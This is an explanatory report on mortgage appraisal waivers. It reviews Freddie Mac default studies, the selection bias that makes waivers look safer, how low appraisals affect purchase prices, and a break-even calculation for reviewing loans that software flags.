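Heavy use of waivers could also make them harder to get later. In 2018, Fannie Mae considered only past appraisals less than six years old when deciding whether to offer a waiver. Under a rule like that, a home that gets several waivers in a row eventually needs a new appraisal. If many homes reached that point in the same year, lenders would need many more appraisers, and some appraisers might have retired by then for lack of work.

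### How loans with waivers have performed

The most detailed study of defaults comes from Freddie Mac, which has an interest in the success of its own programme. Karamon and McManus compared 3.26 million loans that had waivers with 2.28 million that met the programme's basic requirements but had appraisals, all made between May 2017 and June 2023. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind by the end of 2023.

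| Default rate | Loans with waivers | Loans with appraisals | Expected for the waiver loans without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defaults | 1.09% | 1.66% | 1.20% |
| Excluding Covid payment relief | 0.55% | 0.86% | 0.64% |

The last column adjusts for differences in credit scores, loan-to-value ratios, loan purpose and other recorded features. After adjustment, loans with waivers had 8.9% fewer defaults, or 13.9% fewer when the study excluded borrowers who had paused payments under Covid relief. The second figure amounts to only about nine fewer defaults per 10,000 loans.

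Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. The inspector general wrote in 2018 that, according to both companies, loans with waivers had performed as well as loans with appraisals. It considered the risks small because the programmes were modest in size and had strict requirements, but both programmes have since expanded. Milliman, an actuarial firm, finds that loans with waivers tend to have lower repurchase rates. This is partly because they have to meet stricter credit standards, and partly because a loan without an appraisal can't have an appraisal defect.

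Goodman and Zhu, at the Urban Institute, found that refinancings had become safer relative to purchases. Swanson reports in *Once Considered Inferior, Automated Appraisals Are Helping Stem Default Risk* that refinancings without cash out were 51% riskier than comparable purchase loans from 2000 to 2009, but only 11% riskier from 2010 to 2017. Better models and more reliable appraisals could explain this, but so could other changes in lending after the financial crisis. The study doesn't compare loans with and without waivers.

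### Why waivers look safer

Freddie Mac offers an appraisal waiver only when its software can support the home's value and finds no serious problem with its condition. Loans that don't qualify for a waiver need an appraisal, so they end up in the comparison group. If two loans have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio but the software could support only one home's value, the other loan is probably riskier.

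When lenders order appraisals only for doubtful homes, appraisals can look harmful even if they help. Suppose that, without appraisals, 0.5% of loans on safe homes and 1% of loans on doubtful homes would default. If appraising the doubtful homes prevents one in ten of their defaults, 0.9% of loans with appraisals still default, compared with 0.5% of loans without them.

| | Default rate without an appraisal | Default rate with an appraisal | What the lender observes |
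|---|---|---|---|
| Safe homes | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.5%, with waivers |
| Doubtful homes | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9%, with appraisals |

The loans with waivers default 44% less often than the others, even though the waivers raised their default rate from 0.45% to 0.5%.

Karamon and McManus acknowledge the problem and try to correct for it in a footnote. Their correction relies on the lack of a Freddie Mac model estimate for some homes, which made a waiver less likely for reasons that may have little to do with the borrower's risk. With this correction, the estimated benefit of waivers shrank by 63%, or by 57% without the Covid cases, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The correction is imperfect because homes without an estimate are probably more often rural or unusual, and their owners may default at different rates for other reasons. The study is therefore little evidence that waivers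 made loans safer, and a small increase in defaults remains possible.

Early repayment also favours waivers, because a borrower who has paid off a loan can no longer default on it. In the first part of Freddie Mac's sample, loans with waivers were twice as likely as the others to end early. *Mortgage Appraisal Waivers and Prepayment Speeds* (Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu, 2022) found a similar pattern at both companies in 2020. Most of the gap came from other differences between the loans, such as borrowers' credit scores.

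The results may not apply to the purchases with small deposits that became eligible for waivers in 2025. In Freddie Mac's study, the loans with waivers had an average loan-to-value ratio of 64%, and 87% of them were refinancings. House prices also rose strongly over much of the period, which can protect a lender from losses on an overvalued home. If a home worth $370,000 is valued at $400,000, a price rise of about 8% makes up the difference. The newer loans have had less than two years to default and haven't been through a large fall in prices.

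Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could run a better test by ordering appraisals for a random sample of homes that qualify for waivers. Because defaults are rare, they would need roughly 250,000 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in default rates. Comparing the valuations with later sale prices would take far fewer loans.

### What buyers lose

A low appraisal can save a buyer money. Fout and Yao (2016), in *Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract*, studied applications for home purchases from September 2011 to August 2012, including sales that fell through. They found that 8.2% of appraisals were at least 2% below the contract price. A low appraisal raised the buyer's chance of negotiating a lower price from 8% to 51%, and the chance of a delay or cancellation from 25% to 32%.

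Fout, Mota and Rosenblatt (2020), in *When Appraisers Go Low, Contracts Go Lower*, give two reasons why prices fall after a low appraisal. Some buyers can't easily afford the higher financing costs, so the seller may have to cut the price to keep the sale. Others can afford them but take the appraisal as a sign that they are paying too much. The study found that low appraisals lowered prices without making an application much less likely to end in a loan. This is more reassuring than Jackson's finding that low appraisals more than double the chance of rejection.

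If low appraisals cause the whole rise from 8% to 51%, they produce an extra price cut in about 3.5% of purchases. Assuming an average cut of $10,000, an invented figure, buyers gain about $350 per appraisal, or nearly two-thirds of a $550 fee. Sellers lose the same amount, so the price cuts produce no net gain for buyers and sellers combined.

The gain would probably be smaller on purchases that qualify for a waiver, because the price has already passed a check by Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software. A buyer who still has doubts can get an appraisal anyway. A refinancing has no purchase price to renegotiate.

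### A break-even example

An illustrative calculation shows when review could pay for itself through lower loan losses. Suppose review catches a serious overvaluation in 3% of loans, 5% of those loans would otherwise default, and each default would cost the lender an extra $30,000. The average gain per loan is

3% × 5% × $30,000 = $45

At $550 per appraisal, reviewing every loan costs about 12 times as much as it saves. If the lender instead reviews only loans that its software flags, it might find serious overvaluations in 40% of them, with a default risk of 15%. The gain per reviewed loan is then

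40% × 15% × $30,000 = $1,800

Both sets of figures can describe the same lender if its software flags few loans. Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans, of which 300 have serious overvaluations. Its software flags 150 loans, including 60 of those 300.

| Loans reviewed | Number | Cost of review | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | $5,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Flagged | 150 | $82,500 | $270,000 |
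| Not flagged | 9,850 | $5,417,500 | $180,000 |

Reviewing 1.5% of the loans provides 60% of the benefit, because the flagged loans are more often overvalued and more likely to default. The software still misses 240 of the 300 overvaluations, but finding them would cost far more than it would save.

The appraisal fee is the only input that is well known. The 5% default rate looks high for recent loans, though it would be more realistic in a housing crash. Milliman (2026) expects roughly 2% of loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to fall at least 180 days behind at some point. Overvalued loans are riskier than average. Karamon and McManus cite a study of loans sold to private investors in which those with appraisals more than 5% above a model's estimate were 34% more likely to become delinquent. Raising the 2% rate by a third gives about 2.7%, and using that instead of 5% would cut the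 gain from reviewing every loan from $45 to $24.

No study described here measures how often review catches a serious overvaluation. ACES Quality Management's *Q4 2025 ACES Mortgage QC Industry Trends* reports that lenders' own checks found critical defects of any kind in 1.5% of loans in 2025. This suggests that 3% may be too high, although those checks could miss an inflated value that an appraiser had confirmed. The $30,000 loss, 40% catch rate and 15% default risk are assumptions that a lender would have to replace with its own figures.

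The case for reviewing flagged loans doesn't depend on the exact catch rate. With a default risk of 15% and a loss of $30,000, review pays for itself if it catches a serious overvaluation in about 12% of flagged loans, or 19% if an appraisal costs $850. With a default risk of 5%, the required catch rate rises to 37%, even at the lower fee.

The calculation leaves out false alarms. If a wrongly low appraisal costs the buyer and seller $2,000 in delays or a lost sale, and this happens in 4% of loans, the average cost is $80 per loan, more than the $45 gain from reviewing every loan. The calculation also leaves out the buyer's gain from renegotiation, and any fraud that the prospect of an appraisal deters.

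The borrower usually pays the appraisal fee, so lenders don't bear most of these costs and may order appraisals that cost more than they save. One way to find out whether appraisals are worth their cost is to pay for them on a random sample of loans that the software didn't flag. In this example, a sample of 500 would cost $275,000 and should include about 12 serious overvaluations.
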